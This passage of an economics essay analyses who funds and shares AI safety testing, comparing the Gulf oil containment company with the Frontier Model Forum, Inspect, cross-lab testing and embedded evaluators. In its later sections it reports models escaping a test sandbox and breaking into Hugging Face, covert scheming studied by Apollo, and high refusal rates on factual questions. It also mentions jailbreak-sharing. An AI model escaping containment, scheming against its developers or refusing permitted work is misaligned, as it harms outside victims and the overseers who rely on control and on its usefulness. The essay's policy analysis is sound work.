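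Fees alone would probably not have brought in many users. *Testimony of Molly K. Macauley* (2011) notes that companies had drilled more than 14,000 deepwater wells with only minor spills before Macondo, which suggests, very roughly, one disaster per 14,000 wells. If fast containment would save a driller $10 billion, access to the equipment is worth about $700,000 per well, so the driller would refuse to pay a $2 million fee. It might also expect to get the equipment without paying, because a long spill and another moratorium would hurt the members too, and their threat to withhold help would be hard to believe.

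On November 8, 2010, the Interior Department (2010) announced that its offshore regulator, BOEMRE, would check whether each driller had access to equipment that could contain a deepwater blowout. BOEMRE presented this as guidance on existing rules, but its *Approval Requirements for Activities That Involve the Use of a Subsea Blowout* shows that drillers had to supply the information to get a well permit. A driller now had to compare the fee with the value of the whole well, so if it expected to earn $50 million from the well, it would pay the $2 million.

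Without a fee, the permit rule would not have spread the cost, because any driller could have named the members' system in its application and paid nothing.

| Arrangement | What a driller outside the group does | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Free access, no permit rule | relies on borrowing the equipment in an emergency | members |
| Fee, no permit rule | refuses the fee and still hopes to borrow | members |
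| Free access, permit rule | names the system in its permit application | members |
| Fee and permit rule | pays the fee and drills | members and outside users |

The dates only partly fit this explanation. The founders made their commitment more than three months before the notice, so the notice didn't prompt the first billion dollars, although they may have expected something like it. The other six companies joined after the notice, but the end of the containment company's formation period on March 31, 2011 may also have hurried them. A non-member applied for a permit in June 2011, but that is only one application.

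Drillers also had a choice of supplier. Helix, whose vessels had worked on the Macondo spill, offered its own system. *Gulf Rig Permits Pick-Up As Containment System is Adopted* (Buchanan, 2011) reports that the regulator approved four deepwater permits relying on Helix technology between late February and March 2011. Chevron then received a permit for a well that relied on MWCC's capping stack. The rival group, HWCG, later agreed to pay Helix an annual fee to keep Helix's equipment available, according to MarineLink's *Gulf of Mexico*.

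Although two containment systems for a rare emergency look like duplication, the second partly serves to keep the biggest oil companies from overcharging smaller competitors. The law required every deepwater driller to find a supplier, and the biggest companies owned one of the two. Without an alternative, they could have charged smaller competitors whatever they liked.

### What the rule left unfunded

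Drillers have a reason to pay for whatever the regulator checks, but not for much beyond it. Macauley, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, warned Congress in April 2011 that the new systems seemed designed for a repeat of Deepwater Horizon. For example, MWCC's planned system could not have contained the 1979 Ixtoc I spill, in which the sinking rig came to rest on top of the well. It also didn't appear to address several wells blowing out at once.

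Macauley's reasons for expecting too little containment research are similar to the reasons for expecting too little investment in a shared testbed. A company that improves containment can't collect all the benefit, and because the law caps its liability, it doesn't bear all the harm from its own spills. She also pointed out that oil companies set up a similar cooperative for cleaning up oil after the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989, but their spending on cleanup research declined after the mid-1990s. By the time of the Macondo blowout, they were investing little or nothing in it, according to staff of the government's oil spill commission.

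MWCC seems to have maintained its equipment. In 2011 the company was testing its capping stack every quarter. AOG Digital's *MWCC Partners with W-Industries On A Multi-Million Dollar Project* later reported that the company had nine members, which still accounted for about 70% of deepwater drilling in the Gulf, and was spending further on equipment. The permit requirement gives members a continuing reason to pay for upkeep, because a system that stopped working would no longer get anyone a permit. BSEE now lists the original notice, *NTL 2010-N10* (2010), as expired, but federal drilling regulations have included a similar requirement since 2016. It is harder to tell whether the members also fund research on unfamiliar kinds of blowout. Macauley suggested adding public-interest members to the board or an outside expert panel, and publishing what the company spends.

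An AI version would require each developer to show, before releasing a model, that it had access to an adequate testing facility. Whoever built the facility could then charge for access. Charging would suit the parts of a testbed that have limited capacity, such as guarded test environments and the staff who operate them. It would work badly for code, because a fee would turn away users who cost almost nothing to serve. Under the theory of access prices, a high enough fee would also make developers race to build too early.

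A regulator would find an AI testbed harder to check than a capping stack. An inspector can watch engineers pressure-test a stack, but nobody has an equally clear way to prove that a test would catch a dangerous model. If the rule required only access to some testbed, most developers might choose the cheapest one that qualified. Congressman Edward Markey objected that the oil companies' plan should also include investment in preventing blowouts. Testing a model before release is closer to prevention than to containment, so a developer that skips it may do harm that no shared equipment can undo.

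### The Frontier Model Forum's small pool

In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that works on severe risks such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum publishes guidance on testing, runs expert groups and now manages the AI Safety Fund, which pays outside researchers.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, the forum's operating revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The money for the $12 million AI Safety Fund came from the forum's four founding companies and from philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, but the report doesn't separate the companies' share. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants, an average of about $330,000 each, and just over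 $5.2 million to 11 recipients in its second round in November 2025, an average of about $470,000 each.

Some of this money paid for shared tests. One recipient, SecureBio, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Many of the questions include original photographs. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but held them back for a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

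These sums are tiny for companies of this size. Split evenly among six members, the forum's $3 million is $500,000 each. California counts a frontier developer as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, and $500,000 is 0.1% of that threshold. The members' actual revenues are far higher. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a news report that Meta hired an AI specialist from Apple in 2025 with a pay package of more than $200 million. The AI Safety Fund is about 6% of that. Each founder of the oil companies' system committed about 20 times as much as the entire fund.

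The members have pooled very little of their spending on testing, though these figures don't show the total because they leave out the members' own staff and computing power. The oil companies had strong reasons to pool more, since a moratorium had halted their deepwater drilling and they soon had to prove they could contain a spill to get a permit. The AI developers faced neither pressure when they set up the fund.

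### Sharing inside a club

In March 2025 the forum's members agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in AI models, threats from attackers and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The information can include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. In February 2026 the forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop test data on prompts that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes.

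Outsiders don't get this material, so the arrangement is a club good. Excluding outsiders stops them from free-riding, but a member can still take more than it gives, because sharing is voluntary and the forum doesn't publish who contributes what. Exclusion also means that a developer outside the forum may release a model with a weakness that members already know how to fix, and a resulting accident could hurt the members too. The forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, which would reduce this risk.

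The risk of leaks is a good reason to keep some tests inside a small group, though. Suppose a set of secret test questions is worth $1 million a year to each user but becomes worthless once anyone leaks it, and each user has a 10% chance of leaking it in a given year. The next table shows the expected combined value.

| Number of users | Chance that nobody leaks | Expected combined value ($ million) |
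|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 2.2 |
| 6 | 53% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 35% | 3.5 |
| 15 | 21% | 3.1 |

Beyond about ten users, each additional user adds more risk than benefit. If the chance of a leak were 5% per user, the best size would be about 20 users. A club of six therefore isn't obviously too small for sharing secret scenarios. However, keeping ordinary testing code inside the club would deny it to others with no gain in secrecy.

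### Would joint testing break competition law?

Rivals that work together on tests may worry about antitrust law, which protects competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide customers or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

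The case that joint testing is lawful is fairly strong. Developers that write a test together don't thereby agree on prices or on how much to sell. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, also points to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It tells courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit a successful plaintiff to the damages actually suffered instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks that well-drafted safety projects could qualify. Economics lends some support here as well, since in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model a joint research budget leads to more research and lower prices when most of the benefit spills over to rivals. (With little spillover, it does the opposite.)

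The legal danger grows when a test result has consequences. If developers agree that nobody will continue work on a model that fails, they have agreed to limit output. Felstead examines four versions of such a pause, first proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

| How the pause comes about | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | little, because there is no agreement |
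| Developers sign a contract to pause | considerable, and courts might condemn it automatically |
| Each makes a contract with the same auditor, whose warnings also stop the others | still resembles a limit on output, but easier to defend |
| A law requires the pause | none |

If developers in a joint project agreed to keep prices high enough to pay for testing, that would be price fixing, whatever their motive. Rivals could also learn from shared test results on unreleased models what a developer's next product can do.

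Felstead argues that legal uncertainty alone can deter useful projects. Anthropic told a US government agency in 2024 that clearer rules would help determine whether and how developers can collaborate on safety standards. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones. Felstead suggests this may have been because of antitrust fears, but they may equally have wanted to protect trade secrets. Companies can also benefit from blaming the law when they don't want to cooperate, so their complaints are weak evidence of how much the law holds them back.

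In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew guidelines that had described which collaborations were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. In June 2026 Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share (Meserole 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum's members already exchange such information under procedures meant to comply with antitrust law, so the uncertainty hasn't entirely prevented sharing.

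Antitrust law also can't explain why the AI Safety Fund is so small, because grants to independent researchers don't limit anyone's output. The oil companies committed $1 billion to a joint project and worked closely with the Interior Department on it, which suggests that rivals can share expensive safety equipment when they want to.

Felstead proposes several remedies. Congress could allow developers to agree to limit output, as long as the limits are temporary, tied to a specific danger and open to review. It could also copy the antitrust exemption that a 2015 law gives companies for sharing information about cyberattacks. The two agencies could restore their guidelines, or developers could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan. New guidelines would be quicker than a law but give less protection, since state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring cases too.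 Under a broad exemption, a few leading developers could use safety as a pretext to delay products together or shut out smaller competitors, so Felstead wants any exemption for pauses to be narrow.

A developer that publishes a testbed on its own runs little antitrust risk because it needs no agreement with anyone. Publishing alone therefore looks like the safest arrangement legally, even though it is the most exposed to free-riding. Handing a tool to an independent maintainer, as Anthropic did with Meridian Labs, also lets rivals improve the same software without dealing directly with each other.

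### Inspect: the government builds the framework

In May 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, the framework on which Anthropic built Petri. It is free, and anyone may change it. A test in Inspect has a dataset of questions or tasks, a solver that sets out how the model should attempt them, and a scorer that marks the results. The same test can run on models from different companies. If a task requires the model to run code, Inspect can confine that code to a sealed-off environment.

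AISI also works with outside organizations on Inspect Evals, a public collection of contributed tests. Developers use Inspect at least indirectly. Google DeepMind built its auditing framework, Gram, on Petri, so two competing companies' audit tools use code that British taxpayers paid for.

In theory, public money can crowd out private money completely. In the example with developers A and B, a government grant would only replace A's own spending, dollar for dollar, until A paid nothing. The government would have to pay the full $10 million to reach the efficient level through grants.

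The government could get the same result for $4 million by paying 40 cents of every dollar that A puts into the testbed, which is the share B pays under Varian's refund scheme. If the public gains a further 5 ln G, the efficient level is $15 million, and the government would have to pay 60% of it, or $9 million.

Because Inspect is a finished tool rather than a grant, it could affect developers' spending in two ways. Developers can use it instead of writing their own software for running tests. This crowding out would be useful, because a second copy of the core software adds little. The nonprofit evaluator METR, for instance, moved to Inspect from its own framework, Vivaria. Inspect also makes new tests cheaper to build, so developers may build more of them. Anthropic's Petri is an example, although the company already had auditing agents and might have released something similar without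 Inspect.

The evidence can't show whether Inspect led developers to do more or less of their own work on testing. None of them publishes what it spent on evaluation software before or after May 2024. Even if their spending rose, more capable models and new laws could have caused the increase. Answering this would require records of the hours their engineers spent on test software and on test scenarios, ideally at companies that adopted Inspect at different times.

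Inspect doesn't belong to a company that sells AI models, so developers have less reason to suspect it of favoring a competitor. But its upkeep depends on the British government's budget and priorities, and on contributors who may have little secure funding, like the programmer who asked for donations to keep working on it.

### Which problem each arrangement solves

The oil companies came closest to solving the problem of cost, helped by the government's permit rule, which also protects upkeep. The AI developers' forum mainly gives its members a safe way to exchange material that would be dangerous to publish. Inspect does best on access and neutrality.

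| Arrangement | Cost | Access | Neutrality | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Well Containment Company | members and outside users share it | any driller in the Gulf, for a fee | weak, because the members control the board | strong for existing equipment, doubtful for new research |
| Frontier Model Forum and AI Safety Fund | members and donors share it, but the sums are small | members only for exchanged information, wider for some funded tests | outsiders build the funded tests, but members run the forum | uncertain, because the fund has awarded most of its money |
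| Inspect | taxpayers pay for the core | free to everyone | fairly strong, because AISI sells no models | depends on public budgets and outside contributors |

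## Testing inside the developers' own systems in 2025 and 2026

Anyone can download Inspect or Petri, but other parts of a testbed are scarce: unreleased models, the computing power to test them, secure rooms to work in and the staff who trained the models. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried two ways of sharing these. They tested each other's models in 2025, and in 2026 they began giving outside evaluators desks inside their companies.

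### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company gave the other API access, which lets outside software send a model questions and collect the answers. They also relaxed some of the filters around their models so that the filters wouldn't interfere with the tests. The testers supplied their own scenarios and staff.

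According to VentureBeat, models that reason before answering were generally good at resisting attempts to get round their safety rules. It also reported that Anthropic published results in which its competitor OpenAI's o3 looked better aligned than Claude Opus 4. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

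Anthropic says such exchanges help because there are too many ways to design a test scenario for any single team to try them all. A rival's tests therefore add to a developer's own work, whereas in Varian's model they would replace it.

An exchange is also easier to sustain than one-sided help. Suppose it costs a developer $2 million to test its rival's model, and finding the model's faults is worth $5 million to the rival. A developer that tests its rival's model and gets nothing back loses $2 million, but if both test, each gains $3 million. Either could cheat by accepting the other's help and giving none in return. It would gain $5 million once, but the rival would then stop testing its model. With these numbers, cheating pays only if the developer thinks another round is less than 40% likely.

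A developer can credibly threaten to stop an exchange because it can cut off API access in minutes, whereas it can't take back published code from a rival that contributes nothing. But an exchange excludes anyone with nothing to trade, such as a university or a small developer, while a free testbed is open to them.

OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a broader deal in September 2026 but hadn't completed it by September 22, when Rai (2026) wrote *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. Rai describes a legally binding agreement that would give each company API access to the other's commercial models and forbid both from keeping the data. This account relies on The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*.

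A standing agreement would make further rounds more likely. But it would cover only models that paying customers can already use, so its main benefit may be permission to send requests that would normally get an account blocked. It would not give either company access to the other's unreleased models, even though a model can do harm before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that a badly aligned model could do damage during training or internal tests, Axios reported.

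### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a developer can study models before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on September 12, 2026, to bring independent evaluators into the company, and six days later Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises "access comparable to an employee's", so that evaluators can watch models during training and speak directly to staff. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work.

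Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, compared with $12 million in total for the AI Safety Fund. This is still only a plan, and "capacity" could mean many things. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, the deal isn't exclusive and Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Anthropic's rivals should therefore get some of the benefit, though they would presumably have to pay for it.

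Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, but says the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter on what would make such evaluators independent. Their conditions included that an evaluator should have no other significant business with frontier developers and that its pay should not depend on its findings. Accenture may find the first condition hard to meet because it earns money by helping companies adopt AI.

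METR, a nonprofit, says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to those redactions.

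Other evaluators get less access than METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier, reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

In May 2026, METR publicly criticized a section of an earlier Anthropic risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion (METR, 2026). The criticism apparently didn't end the relationship, since Anthropic gave METR more access five months later.

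### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at his company too. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for on-site work, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

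Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers and check whether OpenAI would notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The restriction protects OpenAI if Apollo misunderstands an employee, but it also lets the company leave an awkward fact unconfirmed.

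Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. The table compares these arrangements with METR's work at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and host | Size of the work | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | six people | close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | no approval needed, narrow redactions |
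| Apollo at OpenAI | six people for four months | material relevant to four agreed claims, approved staff | two reports, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks | approved models, documents and researchers | findings, after redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | one training run at first | saved versions of the model and records from that run | findings, after redactions |

By contrast, Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. It will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make models safer, but outsiders will learn less from it.

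Many safety researchers think the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her as saying that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was walking back. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams, and that METR's work will be narrower than METR proposed.

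OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the company also presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord, whose terms fall short of what Altman promised.

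The critics are right that the promise was broken, since an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues would not have normal access. But a broken promise doesn't by itself show investment below the efficient level, because the promise may have been more generous than that. Mowshowitz, who makes the same criticism, also credits OpenAI with choosing good partners when nobody forced it to.

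The small size of the teams is a stronger sign of a shortfall. Apollo's six people will do two person-years of work in four months. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Krell was talking about Anthropic, and his firm may gain from demand for more auditing, but recent experience supports him. Three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people, according to Mother Jones.

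### Why developers limit what outsiders see

Leaks are the main reason developers give. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up too. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR's report came from a project that predates the embedded evaluators, but the same conflict will arise with them.

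Outside evaluators add some risk. Charnock and colleagues warn that people who review several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, although it believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

But a developer probably weighs leaks more heavily than society would. Suppose another month of access is worth $1 million to the developer and $3 million to everyone else, and adds a 5% chance of leaking a secret. The leak would cost the developer $40 million in profit, of which $30 million would go to its rivals. The developer refuses because its expected loss is $2 million and its gain is only $1 million. Society as a whole would lose only the $10 million that doesn't go to rivals, so its expected loss is $500,000, and its gain is $4 million.

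This calculation leaves out McCandlish's other concern, that a leak could speed up a dangerous race. If that caused more than $70 million of harm to the public, refusing access would be right for everyone. So the case for wider access is strongest for material that shows a model's faults but not how to build a better one. Records of how a model behaved in tests often fit this description, but training methods often don't.

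Secrecy can also hide what an evaluator needs to check. John Steidley of the nonprofit Palisade Research explained that only training data and records can show whether a developer trained a model to do well on a particular test. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo wants the same access as an employee so that it could do its job even if a developer were trying to hide something. For the pilot, OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

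### Short deadlines and usage caps

Most outside testing still happens through an API shortly before release. In 2025, METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini (TechCrunch, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). OpenAI denied compromising on safety. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), it said it had given outside testers early versions of o3 and the final candidates. Both accounts can be true, since a tester can have early access and still run out of time.

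Under-investment, secrecy and scarce capacity could each explain these limits. Deadlines can also result from the race to release. If a week's delay costs a developer $10 million, as in the earlier example, so does a week of extra testing on the finished model. Letting testers start a week earlier, on a nearly finished version, costs far less, though staff still need time to prepare that version and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest naming one employee to coordinate this work. A developer that repeatedly leaves testers only a few days is therefore probably spending too little on preparation.

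Usage caps look even cheaper to fix. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, as Gemini models did in some of Google DeepMind's tests, a tester capped at 25 runs has a 60% chance of seeing no misbehavior. With 150 runs, that chance falls to 5%. At $20 per run, the extra 125 runs would cost $2,500, though long hacking tests can cost far more. When extra runs cost this little, a tight cap suggests under-investment relative to the efficient benchmark, unless computing power is unusually scarce that week or the cap protects against theft of the model.

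If developers turn out to loosen the caps when they have spare computing power, for example in the quiet months between releases, then the caps probably exist because computing power is scarce. Secrecy better explains restrictions that save no money, such as keeping assessors off Slack.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the short deadlines and the caps to developers giving access voluntarily. He told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with developers. Testers may therefore complain less in public than in private, and an evaluator that asks for another week risks getting no access next time. A permit rule like the one for oil drillers would change this, because the developer would then need the evaluator.

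### When models under test reach other people's systems

Testing can also hurt people who have no part in it. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed-off environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A wave of similar admissions followed, according to ITPro, including one about an attack on an Australian government website. California then sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, but the courts have not yet ruled on that accusation.

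The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI's employees had to decide how to test a model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it and how soon to resume afterwards. Containment therefore takes skilled people as well as secure software, and it probably gets more expensive as models improve. Chan told Axios it is hard to build a box that can hold something much smarter than its builder.

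A developer has reason to spend too little on containment even if nobody else uses its testbed. Suppose that spending c million dollars a year on containment results in an average of 1/c escapes a year, and that each escape costs the developer $16 million, other developers $9 million (through stricter rules and lost trust), and outsiders such as Hugging Face $39 million. The sum of c and the expected losses is lowest when c equals the square root of the losses per escape, in millions of dollars, that the decision-maker counts.

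| Whose losses count | Loss per escape ($ million) | Best spending ($ million a year) | Average years between escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| All developers' (industry-profit level) | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Everyone's (efficient level) | 64 | 8 | 8 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why cooperation among developers would not be enough. A developer that took full account of the effects on its rivals would still spend only $5 million, because most of the harm falls on people outside the industry. Making the developer pay for all the damage would raise its spending to $8 million. Unlike liability for how others use a free tool, this liability would not discourage a developer from publishing its tests.

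Poor containment can also lead a developer to do too much testing. Suppose a hacking test is worth $300,000 to the developer and another $100,000 to everyone else, but has a 1% chance of causing an escape. The developer's own expected loss is $160,000, so it runs the test. The expected loss to everyone, including the developer, is $640,000, which is more than the test's total value of $400,000. By the efficient benchmark, the developer has spent too much on dangerous test scenarios and too little on the environment that contains them.

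### One contractor, several developers

Several developers traced such incidents to tests run by one contractor, Irregular, a security company previously called Pattern Labs. Developers often rely on the same few testers. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI named Pattern Labs, METR and Apollo as its independent testers, and METR and Apollo have also tested Anthropic's models.

Using one specialist makes sense if it is better at containment than its customers. Suppose each of four developers has a 5% chance a year of a serious mistake if it runs its own test environment, and a specialist that serves all four has a 2% chance. Sharing the specialist reduces the average number of developers affected from 0.2 a year to 0.08. But the chance that all four are affected in the same year rises from about one in 160,000 to one in 50, because a single mistake by the specialist affects all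 four.

Such a failure could stop testing at all four developers at once, perhaps just before one of them releases a model. It could also expose the same victims to several models. The developers could reduce the danger by having someone inspect the contractor's environment, but each has a reason to leave the inspection to another customer. A body such as the Frontier Model Forum could divide the cost of the inspection among them.

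A second contractor would help too, although it might look like wasteful duplication to anyone judging by the five signs. If two facilities each had a 2% chance of a serious mistake in any year, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would fail in the same year only once in 2,500 years on average. But free containment code can spread a flaw as easily as a good design, and two facilities running the same flawed code would be more likely to fail together. Each would remain unsafe until it installed the repair.
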